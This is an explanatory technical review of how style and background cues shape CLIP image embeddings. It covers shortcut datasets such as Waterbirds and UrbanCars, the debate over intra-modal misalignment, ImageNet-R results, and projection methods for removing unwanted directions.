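# Style and background cues in CLIP image embeddings, and projection methods for removing them

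## What is a CLIP image embedding, and what would it mean for style to blur the classes?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The text encoder does the same for a sentence, and training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. People use CLIP to label photographs and search image collections, and as a component of larger systems. They often keep the encoder frozen, meaning they don't change its weights and work only with the embeddings it produces.

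CLIP image embeddings are vectors that carry information about the object in a picture, the picture's style (photograph, sketch, painting, toy) and the object's surroundings. A photograph of a dog shares its class with a pencil sketch of a dog and its style with a photograph of a cat. If the dog photograph's embedding is closer to the cat photograph's than to the dog sketch's, style has blurred the classes for anyone who compares pictures by distance, although CLIP may still label all three correctly.

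### How CLIP learns

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, in batches of N = 32,768 pairs. One encoder processes the images and another processes the texts. Linear maps bring their outputs to the same number of dimensions, and a final rescaling gives every vector length one. The n-th image then has embedding xₙ, and its caption has embedding tₙ. Because both vectors have length one, their inner product xₙ·tₙ equals the cosine of the angle between them, called the cosine similarity. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

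A batch yields N × N similarities between images and texts, of which N belong to true pairs and N² − N to mismatches. Training lowers the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_n\cdot t_n/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{x_n\cdot t_m/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_n\cdot t_n/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{x_m\cdot t_n/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the share of the total weight over all N captions that goes to the correct caption for image n. The second fraction is the corresponding share for a caption, computed over all the images. The loss falls when true pairs become more similar or mismatched pairs become less similar. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights change with similarity. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, adjusted it during training, and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, if one caption's cosine similarity to the image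 is 0.05 higher than another's, it receives e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight.

The formula only compares images with texts, but people also use the embeddings to compare images with each other.

### Prompts and neighbours

Zero-shot classification compares an image with text, with no training on labelled images. To tell dogs from cats, one embeds the image and the prompts "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", then picks the class whose prompt embedding is more similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

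As they point out, the procedure is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. With two classes the decision depends on a single difference:

x·t(dog) − x·t(cat) = x·(t(dog) − t(cat))

Only the part of the image vector that lies along the line between the two prompts affects the label. The rest of the embedding can be as large as it likes and cancels out. (Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, use the same kind of score difference to find out which components inside the image encoder favour one class over another.)

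Other tasks compare images with each other. Retrieval ranks the images in a gallery by their cosine similarity to a query image. Clustering groups images whose embeddings lie close together. A nearest-class-mean classifier averages the embeddings of a few labelled examples per class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. In all three, the inner product of two image vectors adds up their agreement along every direction, without singling out the directions related to class. A shared drawing style or a lawn in both backgrounds therefore makes two images more similar, just as a shared species does.

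If style influences the embeddings strongly enough, it weakens class structure, which is the degree to which embeddings of one class lie close together and apart from those of other classes. The usual way to inspect class structure is to plot one histogram of the similarities between images of the same class and another for images of different classes. More overlap between the histograms means weaker class structure.

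### Three animals on three axes

A small invented example shows how the two uses come apart. Suppose that an embedding has three perpendicular axes: one for class (dogs positive, cats negative), one for style (photographs positive, sketches negative), and one for everything that all animal pictures share. Take three images, each with length one up to rounding:

- dog photo: (0.4, 0.6, 0.693)
- dog sketch: (0.4, −0.6, 0.693)
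- cat photo: (−0.4, 0.6, 0.693)

The dog photo and the cat photo have similarity −0.16 + 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.68. The dog photo and the dog sketch have similarity 0.16 − 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.28. A search that starts from the dog photo will return the cat photo before the dog sketch.

Two prompts that differ only in class could be (0.5, 0, 0.866) for dog and (−0.5, 0, 0.866) for cat. The dog photo scores 0.80 against the dog prompt and 0.40 against the cat prompt. The dog sketch gets the same two scores, because the prompts' style component is zero and the sketch's style component of −0.6 therefore adds nothing to either score. The cat photo scores 0.40 against the dog prompt and 0.80 against the cat prompt, so all three images are labelled correctly. Zero-shot labels can therefore be accurate even when an image's nearest neighbours share its style rather than its class. High accuracy on a benchmark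 of artworks and sketches, such as ImageNet-R, does not rule this out.

The obvious repair is to delete the style axis. The tool for this is an orthogonal projection, a linear map that keeps the part of a vector inside a chosen subspace (the set of all weighted sums of a few directions) and deletes the rest, or does the reverse. To delete a single direction u of length one, subtract the vector's component along it:

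x′ = x − (x·u)u

In the example, u is (0, 1, 0). The subtraction leaves vectors of length 0.8, which we then rescale to length 1. The similarities change as follows.

| Pair | With the style axis | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo and dog sketch | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Dog photo and cat photo | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Dog sketch and cat photo | −0.04 | 0.50 |

The two dog embeddings are now identical, and the cat embedding differs from both. The projection removed a competing contribution to the inner product, leaving the class information that was already there.

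The example favours projection by making style exactly perpendicular to class. If someone estimates the style direction slightly wrongly, as (0.6, 0.8, 0), it leans towards the class axis. Deleting that direction moves the dog photo's class coordinate from 0.4 to −0.03, on the cats' side, and its nearest neighbour is still the cat photo. A linear method's success depends on how well one can find the unwanted direction and on how much class information lies along it.

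### Real dogs and cats

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, report something similar on a very easy dataset of dog and cat pictures. With a mid-sized CLIP model, zero-shot classification using text prompts was 99.6% accurate. When they replaced the prompts with one example image per class, accuracy fell to 84.2%, but with sixteen examples per class it rose to 99.7%. Retrieval scored 99.3 with text queries and 87.1 with image queries.

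The invented example suggests why sixteen images help so much. If the only dog example is a sketch and the only cat example is a photo, a new dog photo is classified as a cat. When many dogs in both styles are averaged, the positive and negative style coordinates cancel. Radford and colleagues gave much the same explanation for their finding that zero-shot CLIP matched a classifier trained on four examples per class. One image contains many visual concepts, so a single example doesn't show which of them is meant.

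Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Cross the Gap*. They argue that similarities between images are badly calibrated because CLIP's training loss constrains only image-text similarities. To test this, they converted each query image into a text embedding by optimising a made-up word until the embedding of "a photo of" plus that word came close to the image embedding. Searching with these text embeddings raised the average retrieval score over fifteen datasets from 39.2 to 41.2 for a small CLIP model and from 52.0 to 55.3 for a large one. The same conversion lowered the small model's zero-shot accuracy from 61.9% to 56.4%, as they expected, because it replaces an image-text comparison with one between two texts. *IsoCLIP* (2026) also treats CLIP's image-image similarities as sub-optimal, and offers a correction that needs no training.

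Herzog and Wang reply on two fronts. The first is algebraic. If an embedding has d dimensions, then an image's similarities to d texts determine its vector completely (provided the text vectors are linearly independent), and so they determine its similarity to every other image. Image-image similarities are therefore not arbitrary, though this does not make them suitable for any particular task. The second reply is empirical and, to my mind's eye of the evidence, weightier:

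 the image-only networks DINOv2 and DINOv3, whose training does compare images with images, did worse than CLIP on the same dogs and cats, with 76.2% and 80.2% accuracy from one example per class. A missing image-image term in CLIP's loss cannot explain a weakness that networks with such a term share. Herzog and Wang concede that this does not prove CLIP free of misalignment. It does make ambiguity the better explanation of these particular numbers.

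One projection method embeds prompts for the ImageNet class names, finds the perpendicular directions along which those text vectors vary most, and keeps only the part of each image embedding that lies in the subspace they span. Averaged over eleven datasets, this raised the accuracy of a nearest-class-mean classifier from 43.4% to 50.7% with one example per class, and from 73.5% to 77.5% with sixteen. The smaller gain with sixteen is what one would expect if averaging had already cancelled part of the unwanted variation. On a set of driving scenes, where the labels were the weather and the time of day, the same projection made retrieval worse by 2.3 and 1.0 points. Whether background is a nuisance depends on the labels, so a method that removes it for one task can remove information that another task needs.

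### Shortcuts and the worst group

Averaging stops helping when the unwanted cue is correlated with the class. If every labelled dog is a sketch and every labelled cat is a photo, the class means differ in style too, and a new dog photo is classified as a cat however many examples there are. A cue that accompanies a class in the data but does not define it is called a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used the word for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Later authors also use it for the cue, or call the cue a spurious attribute.

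Waterbirds is one of two artificial datasets that recur in this research. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, but in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

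*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset of images made by pasting a car onto an urban or country scene and putting a second object beside it, such as a stop sign or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars (sedans, hatchbacks) from country cars (trucks, vans). The scene and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time in the training set, independently of one another, and half the time in the test set.

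Each combination of class and shortcut value forms a group, which makes four groups in Waterbirds and eight in UrbanCars. Some groups are tiny. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives 4,000 UrbanCars training images for each class of car, so only about ten per class have both a scene and an object that usually appear with the other class.

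Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all the groups. It matters because the usual average weights each group by its share of the training set, so a classifier could misclassify every doubly mismatched car and lose only a quarter of a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds but got 60.0% in its worst group. On UrbanCars, *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports an average of 98.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 20.0% for ordinary training. Li and colleagues object that with two shortcuts the worst group captures only the case where both mismatch, so they also report the drop in accuracy for each shortcut separately.

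Those networks learned their shortcuts from the skewed training sets. Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on those sets, but it still does much worse on some groups than others. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 84.4% on Waterbirds and 45.3% in the worst group. The paper also embeds the backgrounds without the birds, and finds that when a background alone is closer to one class prompt, the full image tends to be closer to it too. In terms of the three axes, the line between the prompts now has a component along the unwanted cue. The dog sketch and the cat photo keep their correct labels only while the style component of that line is less than two-thirds of its class component (0.4 divided by 0.6), and above that both labels flip.

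Even then, the class information may survive in the embedding. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) found that changing the background moves an UrbanCars embedding about as far as changing the class. They also classified the images from frozen CLIP embeddings in two ways. Class prompts gave 50.0% accuracy overall, no better than guessing, and 0% in the worst group where both shortcuts were mismatched with the class. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 81.2% overall and 38.7% in the worst such group.

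## How much do style and background move an embedding compared with class?

Mertia and colleagues compared a change of background with a change of class by averaging over pairs of images. They embedded the UrbanCars images with a large frozen CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and grouped the pairs by whether the two images had the same class of car and the same kind of background, urban or country.

| Pair of images | Mean cosine similarity |
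|---|---|
| Same class, same background | 0.630 |
| Same class, different background | 0.589 |
| Different class, same background | 0.584 |
| Different class, different background | about 0.548 |

The last row is calculated from the reported average of 0.551 over all cross-class pairs, of which 9.5% share a background. Changing the background lowers the similarity by 0.041 when the class stays the same and by about 0.036 when the class differs. Changing the class lowers it by 0.046 when the background stays the same and by about 0.041 when the background differs. The two effects are roughly additive, as they would be if class and background lay along perpendicular directions, but these averages are too coarse to establish that.

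The comparison also slightly overstates the effect of class, because the object beside the car usually goes with the class too. Two cars have the same kind of object beside them 90.5% of the time if they are of the same class, and 9.5% of the time if they are not. The averages evidently include pairs with matching and mismatched objects, because weighting 0.630 and 0.589 by the shares of same-class pairs with and without a common background gives 0.626, the mean that Mertia and colleagues report for all same-class pairs. So part of the 0.046 comes from changes of object, such as from a fire hydrant to a cow. If changing the object lowers similarity by even 0.007 on average, the car itself affects the embedding less than the background does.

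### The closest pairs

UrbanCars has 4,000 training images per class, which gives 16 million cross-class pairs. A pair shares a background when one image has the usual background for its class and the other has the unusual one, which happens with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%. The same holds for the object. The two cues vary independently within each class, so the chance of sharing at least one is 1 − 0.905², or 18.1%, a figure that depends on the dataset's composition and not on CLIP.

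Mertia and colleagues then kept only the 986 cross-class pairs whose similarity exceeded a high cutoff, about one pair in 16,000.

| What the cross-class pair shares | All 16 million pairs | The 986 most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| Object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both cues | 0.9% | 47.6% |

Of the pairs that clear the cutoff, 94.8% share a background, an object, or both. Background matters more than the object, since 82.8% of these pairs share a background and 59.7% share an object. A pair that shares both is roughly 800 times as likely to clear the cutoff as a pair that shares neither.

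These few pairs matter because most uses of an embedding depend on which images lie nearby. A search returns the images closest to the query, regardless of the average distance to the rest of the gallery. A classifier is most likely to misclassify images that lie close to images of the other class. In UrbanCars, these are typically images whose surroundings contradict their class, such as a truck in an alley.

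A modest difference in average similarity can make one kind of pair far more common among the closest pairs. For example, two groups of pairs might have similarities that follow bell curves of the same width, with centres one standard deviation apart. Then 84% of the higher group and 50% of the lower group lie above the lower curve's centre, a ratio of 1.7. For similarities more than four standard deviations above that centre, the ratio is about 43. So the 94.8% describes only the nearest cross-class neighbours and doesn't measure how much the background affects a typical embedding.

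The choice of cutoff does not explain the result. Mertia and colleagues tuned it for a linear map that they train on the selected pairs, but they also found that the proportion of pairs sharing a cue rises steadily as the cutoff rises. A more serious limitation is that all 986 pairs were selected to be cross-class. They can show what images of different classes have in common when CLIP places them close together, but not how often an image's nearest neighbour belongs to the wrong class. The pairs are also not independent, since one image of a truck in an alley may lie close to dozens of images of sedans.

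Class clearly influences the distances between embeddings, but an image's nearest neighbour can still be from the wrong class. A random same-class pair is more similar than a random cross-class pair 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, 12.7% of cross-class pairs are more similar than the average same-class pair. For a typical query, that is around 500 of the 4,000 images in the other class.

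Mertia and colleagues also looked at images whose cues contradict their class. On average, these images lie 47% of the way towards the opposite class along the direction that separates the two classes, and a boundary halfway between the classes would misclassify many of them. This direction is the difference between group averages. If those averages reflect the skew of the training set, the direction also contains some background, and the 47% partly measures the cue itself.

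### What two kinds of car can show

UrbanCars is useful because Li and colleagues took its cars, scenes and extra objects from three separate collections and fixed how often each combination occurs. In ordinary photographs, trucks and farm tracks tend to appear together, so nobody could tell how much of the similarity between two such pictures came from the truck. CLIP was not trained on UrbanCars, so the distances between its embeddings of these images reflect what the encoder learned elsewhere.

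However, the ratio between the two effects does not carry over to other data. Both classes here are cars, and a hatchback and a van differ much less than a car and a dog. The backgrounds fill most of the frame and vary widely, from alleys and crosswalks to forest and field roads. With more distinct classes and plainer scenes, class would affect the embedding much more than background. *SpaceVLM* (2025) describes images of the same class in CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred varied classes, as compact clusters of high similarity, separate from other concepts.

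Averages over different cars on different streets also measure the effect of background only roughly. A more precise test would compare an image with a copy in which only the background has changed. UrbanCars allows this because its images are built from separate layers. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) creates such pairs by putting a scene of the opposite kind behind the same car, though it studies how image classifiers use the cues.

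### The misalignment hypothesis

Mistretta and colleagues attribute CLIP's badly calibrated image-image similarities to its training loss and call the defect intra-modal misalignment ("modal" refers to the kind of data, image or text). If two images each have a similarity of 0.25 to the same caption, their similarity to each other can still be anything from −0.875 (2 × 0.25² − 1) to 1.

Their simplest experiment used 25,000 pictures of dogs and cats and a small CLIP model. They first discarded pictures until the prompt for dogs ranked every remaining dog above every cat, and the prompt for cats did the reverse. They then searched the same pictures using dog images as queries, and the ranking was no longer perfect. Mean average precision was 83.1%, and on average 73.2% of the top R results were dogs, where R is the number of dogs in the gallery. Both figures would be 100% if every dog ranked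 above every cat.

Mistretta and colleagues also tested the proposed cause using SLIP, a CLIP-like model with an added loss that pulls together two altered versions of the same image. Converting image queries into text embeddings had improved retrieval by two to three points for ordinary CLIP models, but for SLIP it raised the average only from 35.1 to 35.3 in one size and from 36.7 to 37.1 in another. They conclude that the image-image loss had largely removed the misalignment. In another test, they fine-tuned CLIP at a much higher temperature, which closed the usual gap between image and text embeddings. The conversion then lowered retrieval performance from 27.0 to 24.2.

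In both cases the conversion lost its advantage, but direct image search was also worse than in the comparison model. SLIP's direct image search scored lower than the small CLIP model's (39.2), though the two models differ in more than the added loss. After fine-tuning at the high temperature, direct image search scored 27.0, against 39.3 for a control model fine-tuned at the usual temperature.

*IsoCLIP* bases its argument on the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the embeddings. For each image, one term pulls the image towards its caption. The only term that involves images alone pairs the image with itself and keeps its length fixed. No term pulls one image towards another. On filtered pictures of dogs and cats, the overlap between the histograms of dog-dog and dog-cat similarities was 0.464, where 1 would mean identical histograms. Removing directions that the method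 identifies as specific to images or to texts reduced the overlap to 0.293.

The gradient argument is correct but incomplete, because images also influence one another through their captions. Training pulls two pictures towards nearby points if both captions mention a dog. The drop in overlap also doesn't show that misalignment was the cause. If the deleted directions encoded style and background, removing them would separate dogs from cats even if nothing had been misaligned.

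### An ambiguous question

Herzog and Wang see the fault in the task rather than in the overlap, because a single query image does not specify which of its properties matters. In their view, people use a general-purpose encoder for tasks its makers did not foresee, so its embeddings should capture style, setting and pose as well as the category that one dataset happens to label. Images within a class will then differ, and some will be closer to images of another class.

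*Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) found that CLIP grouped ImageNet's dog pictures mainly by posture rather than breed. One group consisted of standing dogs of different breeds. Such a grouping is useful for finding standing dogs but not for sorting dogs by breed.

Herzog and Wang compared CLIP with two image-only networks, DINOv2 and DINOv3, on dogs and cats. The three models ranked in the same order in retrieval as in one-example classification. In retrieval with image queries, DINOv2 scored 81.8, DINOv3 84.3 and CLIP 87.1. CLIP scored 99.3 with text queries.

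They also compared SigLIP, a CLIP-like model trained only on image-text comparisons, with its successor SigLIP 2, whose training includes an image-image objective. On ImageNet, same-class and different-class similarities overlapped heavily in both models, and the histograms looked almost identical between models. The separation between image-image and image-text similarities was also nearly the same. If the lack of an image-image objective caused the overlap, SigLIP 2 should have less of it.

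That is good evidence against using the histograms for diagnosis. Herzog and Wang also note that adding the same vector to every embedding preserves the distances between them but changes their cosine similarities once the vectors are rescaled to length one. In one of their tests, restoring a shared average before rescaling changed the histogram considerably but barely affected retrieval. A figure such as 0.630 therefore means little on its own and is informative only when compared with others from the same embedding space.

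Their wider results fit the ambiguity account less neatly. Over eleven datasets, they classified images by the nearest class average, using no text.

| Encoder | Training compares images with images | Accuracy, one example per class | Accuracy, sixteen examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 43.4% | 73.5% |
| SigLIP | No | 57.3% | 82.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| DINOv2 | Yes | 59.6% | 78.2% |

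With one example per class, CLIP trails DINOv2 by 16 points, although it leads DINOv2 on dogs and cats. The gap is wider in retrieval on Oxford Pets, a dataset labelled by breed, where a large CLIP model scored 47.2 and DINOv3 scored 82.3. Both encoders received the same queries and labels, so the task was equally ambiguous for both. Ambiguity explains why an encoder can go wrong, but encoders evidently also differ in how much weight they give to the labelled property.

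On UrbanCars, too, surroundings interfere with class far more in CLIP's embeddings than in DINOv3's. The linear classifier that Mertia and colleagues trained on CLIP's embeddings was 38.7% accurate in the worst doubly mismatched group. The same test gave 62.9% for SigLIP and 80.7% for DINOv3, in single runs.

This gives little support to the misalignment hypothesis, because SigLIP also lacks an image-image loss. SigLIP still beats CLIP by 14 points with one example and by 24 points in the worst UrbanCars group, and it almost matches SigLIP 2 in the table. The missing loss therefore can't explain most of CLIP's deficit. The encoders were also trained on different data, and Herzog and Wang warn against attributing differences between them to the loss.

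### Do image-text similarities settle image-image similarities?

Herzog and Wang replied with an algebraic argument that an image's similarities to enough texts determine its vector. In d dimensions, d text vectors can form the rows of a square matrix T. The similarities of an image vector x to those texts are then s = Tx, and if T has an inverse, x = T⁻¹s.

T can lack an inverse even when its rows are distinct unit vectors, although Herzog and Wang state that this condition is enough. For example, the three-dimensional texts (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) are distinct and have length one, but the third is a weighted sum of the other two, so T has no inverse. The images (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) both have similarities of 0.6, 0 and 0.36 to these texts, but their similarity to each other is −0.28. Similarities to the texts therefore cannot distinguish this pair from two copies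 of one image, whose similarity would be 1.

The argument needs d linearly independent texts, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Such a set should be easy to find among millions of captions, so the gap can be repaired. An appendix to their paper gives a second derivation that doesn't require the text vectors, only the image-text similarities and the fact that every image vector has length one. Each image then supplies one equation, and there are d(d + 1)/2 unknowns. For 512 dimensions that is 131,328 unknowns, so the derivation needs at least that many images, not just many more than 512, and their equations must be independent. CLIP's training set easily has enough images, but a single batch of 32,768 does not.

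In practice, training fits the similarities between images and captions only approximately. It constrains an image's position loosely along directions in which captions hardly vary, because moving the image along them has little effect on which caption fits it best. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek, 2026) measured how much CLIP's embeddings vary along each direction, averaging over images and texts. In the large model, 164 of the 768 directions each carried less than about 0.025% of the variance, compared with 0.13% if all directions varied equally. Recovering an image's position along those 164 directions from its text similarities would magnify any error. However, together they hold at most about 8% of the variance among images, and deleting them lowered ImageNet accuracy (counting the correct class among the top five guesses) only from 91.2%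 to 91.1%. They are therefore too weak to explain much of the overlap between classes.

With the repair, the argument broadly holds, but it does not show that the embeddings are organised by class. In the invented three-axis example, image-text similarities to one text vector along each axis would fix the position of every animal picture exactly. The dog photo would still be closer to the cat photo (0.68) than to the dog sketch (0.28), so the ordering follows style. A caption can mention a lawn or a watercolour as well as a dog, so a space that agrees perfectly with its captions need not sort images by class.

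### Is "dominate" a fair word?

Background outweighs class among the closest cross-class pairs in UrbanCars, but on average the two move the embedding by similar amounts. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × similarity. Two UrbanCars images with the same class and background have an average squared distance of 0.74. Changing the background adds 0.08, changing the class adds 0.09, and changing both brings the total to about 0.90. More than four-fifths of that total is therefore already present between images with identical labels. It comes from everything the labels omit, such as the model and colour of the car, the particular street and the object beside the car.

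There is less evidence on style, and it is mixed. *SCFlow* (2025) plotted CLIP embeddings of images with known content and style and found substantial overlap among the groups, which it attributes to the mixing of the two factors. Its own embeddings, trained to separate content from style, had a ratio of between-style to within-style variance about ten times as high as CLIP's. If style dominated CLIP's embeddings, images in the same style should have formed tight groups. DINOv2, which is trained only on images, favours content more than CLIP does. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) reports much higher recall for content than for style from DINOv2's unmodified features.

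*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) goes further and argues that features other than style dominate CLIP's embeddings of artworks. CLIP often misclassified a painting's style when works in different styles had similar subjects. In one case, a Post-Impressionist work had a similarity of 0.167 to the prompt for its own style and 0.171 to the prompt for Academic art. These scores compare images with text, so they may reflect how CLIP embeds the names of art movements as much as the distances between paintings. UrbanCars cannot be used to test the claim about style, because all its cars and scenes come from photographs.

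## What do ImageNet-R and texture tests show about style?

UrbanCars holds style constant, so evidence about style has to come from drawings, paintings, sculptures and pictures with artificial textures. Most tests on these images measure whether a model still identifies the object correctly. A few measure whether the style can be identified from the embedding, and a model can do very well on both kinds of test.

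### Accuracy on renditions

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 cartoons, paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet itself contains few such pictures because its annotators were told to collect only photographs. The ImageNet-R images came mainly from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers picked out the correct results, and graduate students checked their selections. The 200 classes exclude pairs that are hard to tell apart in a drawing, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, so most mistakes on the benchmark are serious.

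A standard ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet's photographs correctly classified 92.1% of photographs from these 200 classes but only 36.1% of the renditions. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images raised accuracy on the renditions by just one percentage point. Training on heavily distorted copies of the photographs raised it to 46.8% and left accuracy on photographs almost unchanged, at 92.0%.

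The gap between the two accuracies can be misleading on its own. Adversarial training, which adds small worst-case changes to the training images, narrowed the gap from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because accuracy on photographs fell more (to 74.9%) than accuracy on renditions did (to 31.4%).

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The sketches were collected independently of ImageNet's photographs.

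*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ViT-B/16, one of the original CLIP models, scored 74.0% zero-shot on ImageNet-R, 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 66.7% on ImageNet's photographs. The score is higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because the model chooses among 200 fairly distinct classes instead of 1,000, not because renditions are easier to classify than photographs. ImageNet-Sketch has the same classes as ImageNet, and changing from photographs to sketches lowers the score by 20.6 points.

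Huang and colleagues also tested more than twenty methods that adjust CLIP or its predictions during use, without labels. The best method on ImageNet-R scored 79.3% there and 70.3% on ImageNet. Most of the methods improved accuracy on both photographs and sketches, but none brought the gap between them below 18 points.

For newer encoders, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models by relative loss:

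relative loss = (accuracy on photographs − accuracy on altered images) / accuracy on photographs

By this measure, Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 61% of its accuracy on ImageNet-R. The largest DINOv2 model lost an average of 10.3% across ImageNet-R and five other kinds of altered image, such as photographs with noise or partly covered by geometric patterns. That was the smallest loss among the 36 models, and a large SigLIP 2 model came close. These averages show that current encoders lose much less accuracy on altered images in general, but they don't isolate the effect of style.

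### How a style-heavy embedding can get the right label

The ImageNet-R test compares each rendition with class prompts, not with other images. As in the invented example with dogs and cats, a drawing's style doesn't affect its predicted label if all the prompts have the same style component, however large the drawing's own style component is.

Suppose style accounts for 96% of the squared length of a drawing's embedding and class for the other 4%. Two drawings with the same style part then have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, even if their class parts point in opposite directions. A drawing and a photograph with identical class parts have a similarity of only 0.04 if their style parts are perpendicular. An image search with a drawing as the query would return almost only drawings, but zero-shot classification could still be perfect.

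In this example, style shrinks the differences between class scores to a fifth of what they would be without it, so other variation in the image can more easily change which class scores highest. High accuracy on ImageNet-R therefore puts an upper bound on how much style interferes with the comparison between images and prompts, but not on how much it contributes to the similarity between two images.

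### Training without renditions

CLIP might classify drawings well because it learned from photographs what a dog looks like in any style, or because its web data already contained many captioned drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training CLIP models from scratch on data without renditions.

An earlier study with the same lead author had removed near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still generalised well. But at least 11 million renditions remained in the training data, and a drawing of a dog can still help CLIP with other drawings even if it doesn't resemble any particular test image.

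For the new experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues hand-labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M, a set of about 200 million captioned web images, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged by texture, counting images with fine surface detail as natural and those with flat or simplified textures as renditions. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the whole set, accepting an image only at a confidence level that gave 98% precision on held-out examples. The classifiers identified 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. These renditions make up 7.9% of LAION-200M, and the estimate rises to 13.9% with the classifiers' ordinary thresholds.

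The same classifiers detected photographs in the benchmarks for renditions. With ordinary thresholds, they labelled 9.8% of ImageNet-R as natural and another 25.8% as ambiguous. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore also built cleaned test sets. Small CLIP models (ViT-B/32), each trained on 57 million images, had the following results on them.

| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
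|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The accuracies are averages over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. When the training data contains no renditions, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half compared with training on the random sample, while accuracy on natural images rises slightly. On the original rendition test sets, accuracy falls less, from 40.7% to 22.0%, because some of their images are photographs.

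The filter also removed the ambiguous images, which make up at least a quarter of LAION-200M. Their absence cannot explain the result, because the mixed training set in the second row also lacks them and its model did best on renditions. A difference in what the images depict is harder to rule out. Some classes appear on the web mostly as drawings or models, so removing renditions also removes most examples of those classes. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that triceratops has many renditions even in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for this, although a shortage in a few classes could hardly halve an average over seven test sets.

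At every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on a random sample on most of the rendition test sets. The gap showed no sign of closing as the sets grew, though more photographs might in principle close it. CLIP's own training set, with 400 million pairs, was about seven times as large as the largest one here.

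Even so, the model trained without renditions was far better than chance, which is at most half a percent on ImageNet-R. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy. Some knowledge of a class therefore carries over from one style to another. But 57 million photographs prepared the model for drawings far less well than they should have if training on captions made an encoder insensitive to style. Much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions evidently comes from captioned renditions. Training on those brings the embedding of a drawn dog closer to that of the text "dog" without requiring it to match the embedding of a photographed dog.

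### Shape against texture

Texture is one part of style that researchers can vary directly. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test, which uses a style-transfer network to give an object of one class the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The test has 1,200 such images from 16 classes. An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither, and the shape bias is

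shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 96% for people, 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and about 60% for zero-shot classification with a large CLIP model. When CLIP's answer matches either the shape or the texture, it therefore matches the texture about 40% of the time. Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither. A model with 360 shape answers, 240 texture answers and 600 that match neither has a shape bias of 60%, and so does a model with 648, 432 and 120.

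Language supervision seems to make classifiers rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that classifiers trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape on a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet.

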